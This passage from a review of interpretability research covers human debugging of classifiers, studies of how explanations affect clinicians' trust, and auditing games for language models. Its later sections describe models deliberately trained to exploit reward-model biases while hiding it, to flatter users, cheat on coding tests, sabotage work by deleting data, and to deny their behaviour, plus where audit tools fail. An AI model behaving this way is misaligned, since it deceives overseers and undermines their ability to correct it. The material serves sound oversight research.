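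The method failed on a third task, detecting abusive language. The network tended to treat harmless texts about women as abusive, and following the workers' answers made this bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers reasonably judged these relevant. One annotator instead switched off every feature involving gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This mostly reduced the bias but lowered F1 on the original data by 4%.

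The 2021 survey, which shares two authors with the *FIND* paper, cites this task as an example of the method working well on an obvious bug. That overstates the result, since the crowd's judgments alone did harm.

### Marking concepts as spurious

In the networks that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues studied, people had to interpret features after training. A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this work because it first scores an input on concepts that people can interpret, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then predicts the class from those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ran six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious. The students saw concepts as image patches in one type of model (PIP-Net) and as words in the other (Post-hoc CBM).

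The models learned two tasks. One was the Waterbirds benchmark, with its misleading backgrounds. In the other, MetaShift, they told cats from dogs, and the animal was correlated with indoor or outdoor scenes. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
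| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

CBDebug, the researchers' own retraining method, gives more weight to training pictures that break the spurious pattern. To find them, it shuffles the class labels, breaking any link between them and the marked concepts, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of concept scores and labels from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a picture's pair probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets a weight of η/(1 − η). For example, a water bird on grass might get η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, and a water bird on a beach η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also adds images of the unwanted concepts to pictures with low weights.

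The students' answers were the same in the last three columns, yet worst-group accuracy for the third model ranged from 13.9% to 51.9%. The repair method therefore had a large effect, so final accuracy is a poor measure of how well the students recognised spurious concepts. Results also varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the 51.9% result.

Students who judged the same model agreed on 98% of the image patches for Waterbirds and 82% for MetaShift, but on only 51% and 45% of the word concepts. Enouen and Galhotra also gave the word concepts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, and told it to treat anything other than a physical attribute of the object as spurious. With its answers, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about as good as with the students' answers. Once the concepts were listed, judging them evidently required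 little insight into the model.

### Why repair looks easier than detection

In the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, most groups failed to reject a defective model. Participants in these repair experiments had an easier task because they didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong. The hockey program obviously needed more data. The graduate students read that their models relied on spurious correlations, with wolves and snow as the example, and that the researchers had added possible spurious concepts to the word list. The crowd workers on the gender tasks read in their instructions that gender words should not count as evidence for either class.

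The experimenters also listed the options, so a crowd worker who sees "Keith" and "Schneider" in a word cloud only has to judge whether these names suggest atheism, without having to find them first.

In the hockey study, arrows also showed people which predictions had become more or less certain after each action, and an undo button let them reverse changes to the words. The crowd workers and students had no such feedback, but their individual mistakes did little harm. A majority of ten can outvote a careless worker, and switching off a useful feature may lower accuracy by only a percentage point or two. An engineer who approves a defective network decides alone, so there are no other votes to correct her mistake.

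None of the three experiments tested whether people would leave a sound model alone. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report the criticism that the bugs in much of this research are obvious enough for simple text processing to remove. Five of the 15 studies they surveyed used the same newsgroup collection, which contains telltale names and punctuation. One surveyed study found that feedback improved the model only slightly when it was already reasonably good.

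The engineer could still divide the work in the same way, with software listing what her network responds to and a radiologist marking whatever has nothing to do with arthritis.

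## When explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

If the engineer releases her network, doctors will see its predictions for real patients, perhaps with a heat map beside each one. Ideally, a doctor who sees a highlighted hospital tag will disregard the prediction. A common worry is that heat maps instead make doctors trust a network more without helping them catch its mistakes.

To test this, researchers need to measure separately how much people trust a model, how often their own decisions are right, and how well they tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose a doctor is diagnosing arthritis with a neural network's help. Without heat maps, she accepts 70% of the network's right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. With heat maps, she accepts 85% and 60%. She trusts the network more but is no better at telling when it is wrong (her sensitivity, d′, stays at about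 0.78). The maps raise her accuracy from 68% to 76% if the network is right for 80% of patients, but lower it from 64% to 58% if the network is right for only 40%. Researchers who tested only the better network would therefore conclude that the maps help.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then saw predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. A random 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

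The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps came from a network that the researchers had trained to predict age, so the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

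| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have restored more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased model, or none of it. They clearly didn't restore all of it, since accuracy stayed well below the baseline.

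In the trial, the estimated drop in accuracy with the biased model was slightly smaller for people who saw maps, so the result doesn't support the concern that maps make people follow a biased model more closely. The model's predictions caused the drop, and the maps were too weak a warning to prevent it.

One reason may be that the clinicians weren't looking for bias. According to the news site Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, which makes them similar to the blinded participants in the 200-person study. The clinicians also had to work out what the maps meant. Someone who saw highlighted collarbones had to realise that bones reveal age and that the model was using age in place of signs of infection. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, or that text might describe a model's reasoning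 better than pictures.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

### Trust depends on the kind of explanation

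The clearest evidence that heat maps can leave trust unchanged comes from *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), in which 1,058 people online guessed the ages of people in photographs. Most participants saw a network's estimate first, and some also saw a heat map that supposedly explained it.

The estimates always came from the same good network, but the maps didn't. One group saw the network's real maps, which focused mainly on the eyes and on lines in the face. Another saw maps from a network with a planted defect: in its training photographs, the background was brighter the older the person was. A third group saw random blobs near the edges of the picture. These are the average errors, along with participants' ratings of how clear and reasonable the explanations were:

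| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 | |
| Estimate and real maps | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and maps from the defective network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random maps | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's estimates made people's guesses more accurate, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's estimates, and the maps didn't significantly change that either. The intervals are still consistent with real maps bringing guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the estimates, and with random maps pushing them up to 1.48 years further away.

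Some participants noticed that the random maps missed the face. One of them wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was a good decision, because the estimates came from a good network and only the maps were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that bad maps don't easily discourage people from relying on a model, but it doesn't show that people would have followed a bad model.

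Trust was also hard to change when people could see exactly how a model worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a simple formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone got the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

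In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose eight-feature formula was hidden. Yet both groups followed the predictions equally closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, the difference in confidence ratings was no longer significant.

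Text has a stronger effect. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each review 80 chest X-rays and say whether they agreed with a finding suggested by an AI model, such as pneumonia. They saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each set came from a different model, but all the suggestions came from the same one, and 70% were right in every set.

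Text explanations raised trust without improving decisions. Participants thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, and they agreed with 67.3% of the suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations. Participants' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions.

Irrelevant statistics can have an even larger effect. Correll and colleagues built a model to fail every Black man and pass everyone else. It was right about 93.7% of bar exam candidates, but a model that passed everybody would have been right about 94.8%. Every participant saw the candidates' profiles and read that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar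 past candidates. The past candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide the model's rule.

The group that saw everything agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also agreed with 89.3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other two. Agreement with mistakes rose about as much as agreement overall, so the extra trust was not selective. The average trust score was 25.3 in the group that saw everything and 16.8 in the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in the other groups.

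The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. People with more information rated the model as fairer on race, but their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

### Data scientists and the feeling of understanding

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted problems that practitioners had described in interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Each participant had a tool that plotted the influence of every feature.

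| Problem in the data | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The participants found 11 of a possible 44 problems, although the researchers asked them about each affected feature. They did much better when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today (10 of 11 saw the problem), but people can see that problem without a chart.

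Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. This happened even with manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often among more experienced people. Some seemed to trust the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

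All 11 data scientists had a tool, so their low numbers don't show that the tools did any harm. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), by a second team led by Kaur, tested this with a control group. The team gave 119 practitioners a dataset and a model and asked them questions about both. Some had only their usual programming environment, some also had charts from an explanation tool, and others had interactive tools.

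People with charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People who used interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, and they reported more mental effort.

The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose the model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and the task is to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it wouldn't reverse the prediction for this passenger, who travelled first class. Someone who has just seen a chart of survival falling with age has little reason to check this answer because it already seems right.

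In an exploratory analysis, more accurate answers were associated with lower confidence and more scepticism, but not with experience in machine learning. Careful people may be both more doubtful and more accurate, so this doesn't prove that doubt improves accuracy. But it is a reason not to judge an explanation tool by how confident its users feel.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured this gap between feeling and performance more directly. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The class depended on a single peak or dip, hidden among random ones of similar size, and a heat map showed where to look. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right area. The maps otherwise looked the same. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback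 and then classified 20 more without it.

People shown fully correct maps predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions, where guessing would give 50%. Those whose maps were 85%, 70% and 55% correct predicted 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. The 70% and 55% groups did significantly worse than the group with fully correct maps, but the comparison with the 85% group was inconclusive.

People's sense of understanding fell much less. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With maps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although the group did hardly better than guessing. Self-ratings correlated with performance only when the maps were fully correct, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). Users who don't know how correct a map is therefore can't tell from their own sense of understanding whether it helped them.

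Good predictions didn't guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people with fully correct maps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test decisions. Only 12 of these 23 could name the pattern the AI used, and nine named a wrong one. An auditor could likewise learn to predict what a network will do and still report the wrong bug.

Baer and colleagues did not test a group without maps, so we don't know whether the maps created the sense of understanding or merely failed to correct it. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice flawed reasoning in a correct map.

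### A sign of competence

People may trust a model too much because they take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is good, whatever the explanation contains. A chart makes it look as if someone has checked the model. This would account for the data scientists who favoured deployment despite nonsensical explanations.

The random heat maps didn't bring people's guesses closer to the network's estimates than the estimates did alone, as they should have if this were the full explanation. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Perhaps a random blob on a photograph is a less convincing sign of competence than a page of accurate statistics.

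The bar exam study fits this idea better but doesn't prove it. Correll and colleagues suggest that the extra information either "soothed" people or "numbed" them with its quantity. Their experiment can't separate these effects because the fullest version could have had both. The accuracy statistics alone can't explain the result, since people who saw them without the charts and similar candidates agreed with the model less often.

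### Detail that uses up attention

An explanation could also do harm by distracting people from the case they are judging. The apartment experiments are the best evidence for this. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

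This is surprising because the formula was a perfectly faithful explanation and showed that a bathroom added a lot to the predicted price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to work out which apartments the model would misprice. But they were examining the model, while the participants were pricing an apartment. Seeing a model's internals may well help an engineer audit it but hinder a doctor who uses it.

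Another possible cause is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the formula guessed well, so they had already written down a price that was much too high, which may have influenced their own estimate. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected less, so the guess can't be the only cause.

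In the fourth experiment, half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The formula also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model. Both results make sense if the formula had kept people from noticing the three bathrooms.

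The warning doesn't isolate the effect of attention, though, because it also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account. Someone who had already noticed the bathrooms but trusted the formula might have changed her estimate because of that instruction.

The practitioners who saw charts finished in a fifth of the time, and they seem to have stopped early because they had found an answer in the charts. Information overload doesn't explain their speed either, since it would probably have slowed them down.

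### Good reasons for a wrong answer

The content of an explanation can mislead people too. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. This is different from whether it was faithful to the model. A text might correctly describe a cloudy area in the lung but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers divided the explanations into four groups:

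| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, yet the radiologists rated its explanations highly. When a wrong suggestion came with a more factually correct text explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

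Bad explanations of right answers also caused errors. When the quality of a heat map didn't match the quality of the suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than without explanations. When the two matched, people did best with both a map and a text explanation, 4.5 points better than with a map alone and 7.1 points better than with text alone. Adding maps also reduced the harm from text on wrong suggestions, where accuracy was 7.3 points higher with both than with text alone.

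Participants took an average of 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text explanations and 36.0 seconds without an explanation, so they weren't simply accepting the text to save time. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text's assertive or human-like tone may have persuaded participants. The model had learned to write from radiologists' reports, which would make its reasons sound professional even when its suggestion was wrong.

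If the engineer's network had a text generator trained on radiologists' reports, it would probably describe the state of the joint and never mention the hospital tag, because radiologists don't cite hospital tags as evidence of arthritis. The description might be accurate, so a doctor could check it against the X-ray, find nothing wrong, and still not know that the prediction came from the tag.

### How to separate the causes

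Each of these causes calls for a different change to the experiment:

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | A real explanation, one with no useful information, and none | The uninformative explanation raises agreement about as much as the real one |
| Lost attention | The same explanation before and after people make their own judgment | People miss odd details of the case mainly when the explanation comes first |
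| Plausible reason | The same wrong prediction with a good reason or a poor one | The good reason raises agreement more |

A long, uninformative explanation could also distract people. Experimenters can check for this by including a very short one, such as a line saying that experts have tested the model. If the short version raises agreement as much as a full page of statistics, distraction is unlikely to be the cause. Experimenters can also ask people afterwards what they remember about the case, since someone who recalls the three bathrooms but accepted the price anyway wasn't distracted.

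Experimenters should test the effect of plausible reasons by randomly assigning good and poor reasons to the same case. Kayser and colleagues instead rated the explanations their model produced, so the X-rays for which it gave good reasons for a wrong suggestion may also have been the hardest to read. They compared accuracy with and without explanations on similar sets of X-rays, which removes much of this problem, but random assignment would remove all of it.

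For the engineer's network, these comparisons should include X-rays that it gets wrong because of the tag. If explanations make doctors agree with the network more often on those X-rays, she should either release it without explanations or not release it.

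## Searching language models for planted behaviours

Since 2025, researchers have adapted the planted-defect experiment to language models in exercises they call auditing games. An auditor of the arthritis network knows that any shortcut must rely on something in the X-ray, but a chatbot answers questions on every subject, and an unwanted behaviour may show up in only a few of its answers.

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave in some unwanted way and confirms that it does. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then examine the model and report what they think is wrong, and the first team grades the report. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common use of these games: measuring how much a tool improves investigators' success. Investigators without the tool have the same role as the control group in the heat map studies.

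The games are harder than those studies because investigators have to describe the defect in their own words and the model has often had extra training to deny it. But investigators have hours or days and can choose what to look at. They also usually know there is something to find, which puts them somewhere between the blinded and the informed participants in the 200-person study.

### Tools for looking inside a language model

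Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is ordinary conversation. Others get the model to write something besides an assistant's reply, such as the user's side of a conversation. Training a model to keep a secret as an assistant may have less effect on what it writes in other roles.

White-box tools read or change the model's internal activity. One of the best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also supplied the sliders in the steering study by Labarta and colleagues. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, h. A single number in this list rarely means anything by itself. An SAE approximates the list as a sum of features:

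h ≈ ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is the activity of that feature on the current word. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

and no f can be negative. The first term makes the approximation accurate. The second penalises activity, so most features are zero on any given word. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

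The features start out unlabelled. To interpret one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and works out what they have in common. Unlike TCAV, an SAE doesn't require the user to supply a concept, which should suit an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything specific. But she still has to choose what text to run through the model and then spot the important feature among the many active ones.

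### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which took place at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The planted defect concerned reward models, networks that developers use in place of human judges to score a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot that has learned about a reward model's mistakes could aim for high scores instead of good answers.

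The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that presented these mistakes as the findings of a study at Oxford. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and to avoid revealing that it was doing so.

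They held back the other five biases to check what the model had learned. The model exploited these five too, though it should have ignored them if it had only learned 47 habits. It also exploited new biases described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other judges, such as mathematicians. Like the spurious score for image networks, this check shows that the model has the planted defect.

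Four teams investigated the model. To win, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the reward model biases. The correct explanation was that the model was exploiting information it had learned about these biases. Marks and colleagues measured how long each team took to discover that the model had learned this information, because the rest was easy after that.

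| Team | Model weights | Training data | SAEs allowed | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the artificial documents in the training data, where they made up 0.01% of 4.5 million text sequences. One researcher on team 1 ran a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours through the model and looked at which SAE features were active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was active on the artificial documents. Team 2 collected strange behaviours by chatting with the model, then ran a list of them through it and found a similar feature.

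Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answers, let the model continue, and noticed that some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found a document through an invented name that kept recurring.

Team 4, which could only send messages to the model, noticed some of the odd behaviours but listed fewer than 15% of them. Without the training data, the team could not rule out that the developers had simply trained the model to show each one.

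### What the game says about SAEs

The fastest team used SAEs, but so did the slowest of the three teams that succeeded. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and skill, so the differences in hours could easily come from who was on each team or from luck.

Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is also less comparable with the other teams' times than it looks, because it is the time of the quickest member of a larger group. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs. One member, working from New York, found the documents before most of the California-based team had woken up. The researchers then split the team in two, with this person in team 1 and everyone who hadn't seen the solution in team 2.

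The teams also differed in their access to the model and its data. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. Team 3 had the weights but used them only to generate text. The most important difference between these two teams was probably access to the training data, although team 4's researchers were also from outside Anthropic.

The most serious problem is that a simple text search could have replaced the fastest route. Marks and colleagues took the sentence team 1 had used and, with a small, freely available language model, searched the training data for texts with a similar meaning. One of the artificial documents was the 20th closest match. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal anything hidden in it. The SAE feature may likewise have been active just because the sentence and the documents were both about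 how AI systems behave.

Marks and colleagues did find cases where SAEs beat this search. If an auditor has an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, searching for similar texts usually finds nothing useful, because a recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. But an SAE feature for reward model bias was active on some such examples. Two such features were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. Only 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers, few enough for an auditor to read through.

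This is good evidence that SAEs can reveal something about the model beyond surface similarity. It is weaker evidence that SAEs would help an investigator, because the researchers already knew the answer. They thought of examining the marker only after seeing one of the features active there.

### Replacing the human teams with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run the same AI agent from scratch many times, with and without a tool. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game from Marks and colleagues to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate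 to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do less well on a new game.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the game again with a newer agent in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. This time, they trained the SAE on general text that did not include the artificial documents, as an auditor might have to do in practice. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward model bias that connects them. This fits the suspicion that SAEs had worked partly as a way of searching the documents.

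The same researchers had more success with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a list of a model's internal numbers in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training improves both until the reconstruction is fairly accurate. Agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, which team 4 had failed to do.

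The descriptions sometimes include false details, and descriptions from a later layer of the model did not mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The change may be fair, but it makes the success rates harder to compare with those from 2025.

The agents did better with only the part of the training data that contained the artificial documents than with all of it. When they had all the data, they assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

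### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers released the benchmark in February 2026, and the figures here come from their later revision.

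Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model it was investigating. It was tested in 13 configurations, each with one extra tool or none. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each run with ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

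| What the agent had besides chat | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that someone else has begun, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
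| Summaries of test conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They worked only when a second language model wrote many different prompts and collected the results. When the agent had to do this itself, the same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. Success on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training against confessing, success was about 34% with or without the white-box tools. On models with stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

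SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model, but they could still help with individual models. One of the easiest models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. Other tools did better on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

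Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is one to find, so the success rates are hit rates with no matching false-alarm rates. Allowing ten guesses also favours a tool that makes the agent's guesses more varied, even if it doesn't help the agent tell which guess is right. If an auditor reported ten possible defects in a real model, someone else would have a lot of checking to do.

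Some failures may also occur because a model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The main *AuditBench* results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

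### Why useful evidence may not help the investigator

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without the agent. They ran a tool on a model with a planted behaviour, then asked a language model whether the tool's output contained information about that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

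The gap comes partly from the comparison itself. The language model that judges the output has the right answer and only has to confirm the behaviour, while the agent has to discover it. The records of the agent's runs also show three more specific causes.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used plain-text continuation, it never tried it. This technique reliably revealed some behaviours when a second model wrote the prompts. On its own, the agent succeeded with those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Underuse is the easiest cause to fix, since software can run the tool automatically.

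Other tools distracted the agent with misleading evidence. Petri, an automated auditor, holds many test conversations with a model and summarises them. Its standard tests mostly concern serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used these questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

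Petri did help with some behaviours. Agents with the summaries recognised a model that gives in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty was more harmful than adding the summaries, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

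The third cause is that the agent saw the right evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model cheated. The agent also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for flattery.

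Running a tool automatically doesn't solve this last problem. *Pando* (2026) tests white-box tools on models that answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every agent sees the same ten questions and answers, some agents also get a tool's output for those questions, and all of them then predict the model's answers to new ones. This setup rules out the first cause, forgetting to run the tool, but *Pando* still reports negative results for current methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also cites a finding that activation oracles give agents no clear advantage.

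Black-box tools are also limited, because they depend on what the model can be brought to write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted gender or race bias in medical decisions. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an agent found it with black-box tools (a correlation of 0.79). This fits the results in *AuditBench*, where the best black-box tools gave the largest gains on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. Those models also disclosed the behaviour more readily.

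How a behaviour is trained into a model also affects how well white-box tools can reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same behaviours into small models by different methods and found large differences in the tools' success.

### Recognising a saboteur among sound models

Two exercises included models without planted behaviours, so it is possible to measure false alarms too. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shorter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit. Two other versions had no sabotage training.

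An automated agent based on Petri first produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, along with scores and a summary report. A human auditor, who was one of the researchers and has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, without having been told. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each of the other models.

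The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The other two were trained on examples of subtler sabotage. The agent had nearly always detected the sabotage in individual conversations and given those conversations high scores, but it lost this information when it combined the results.

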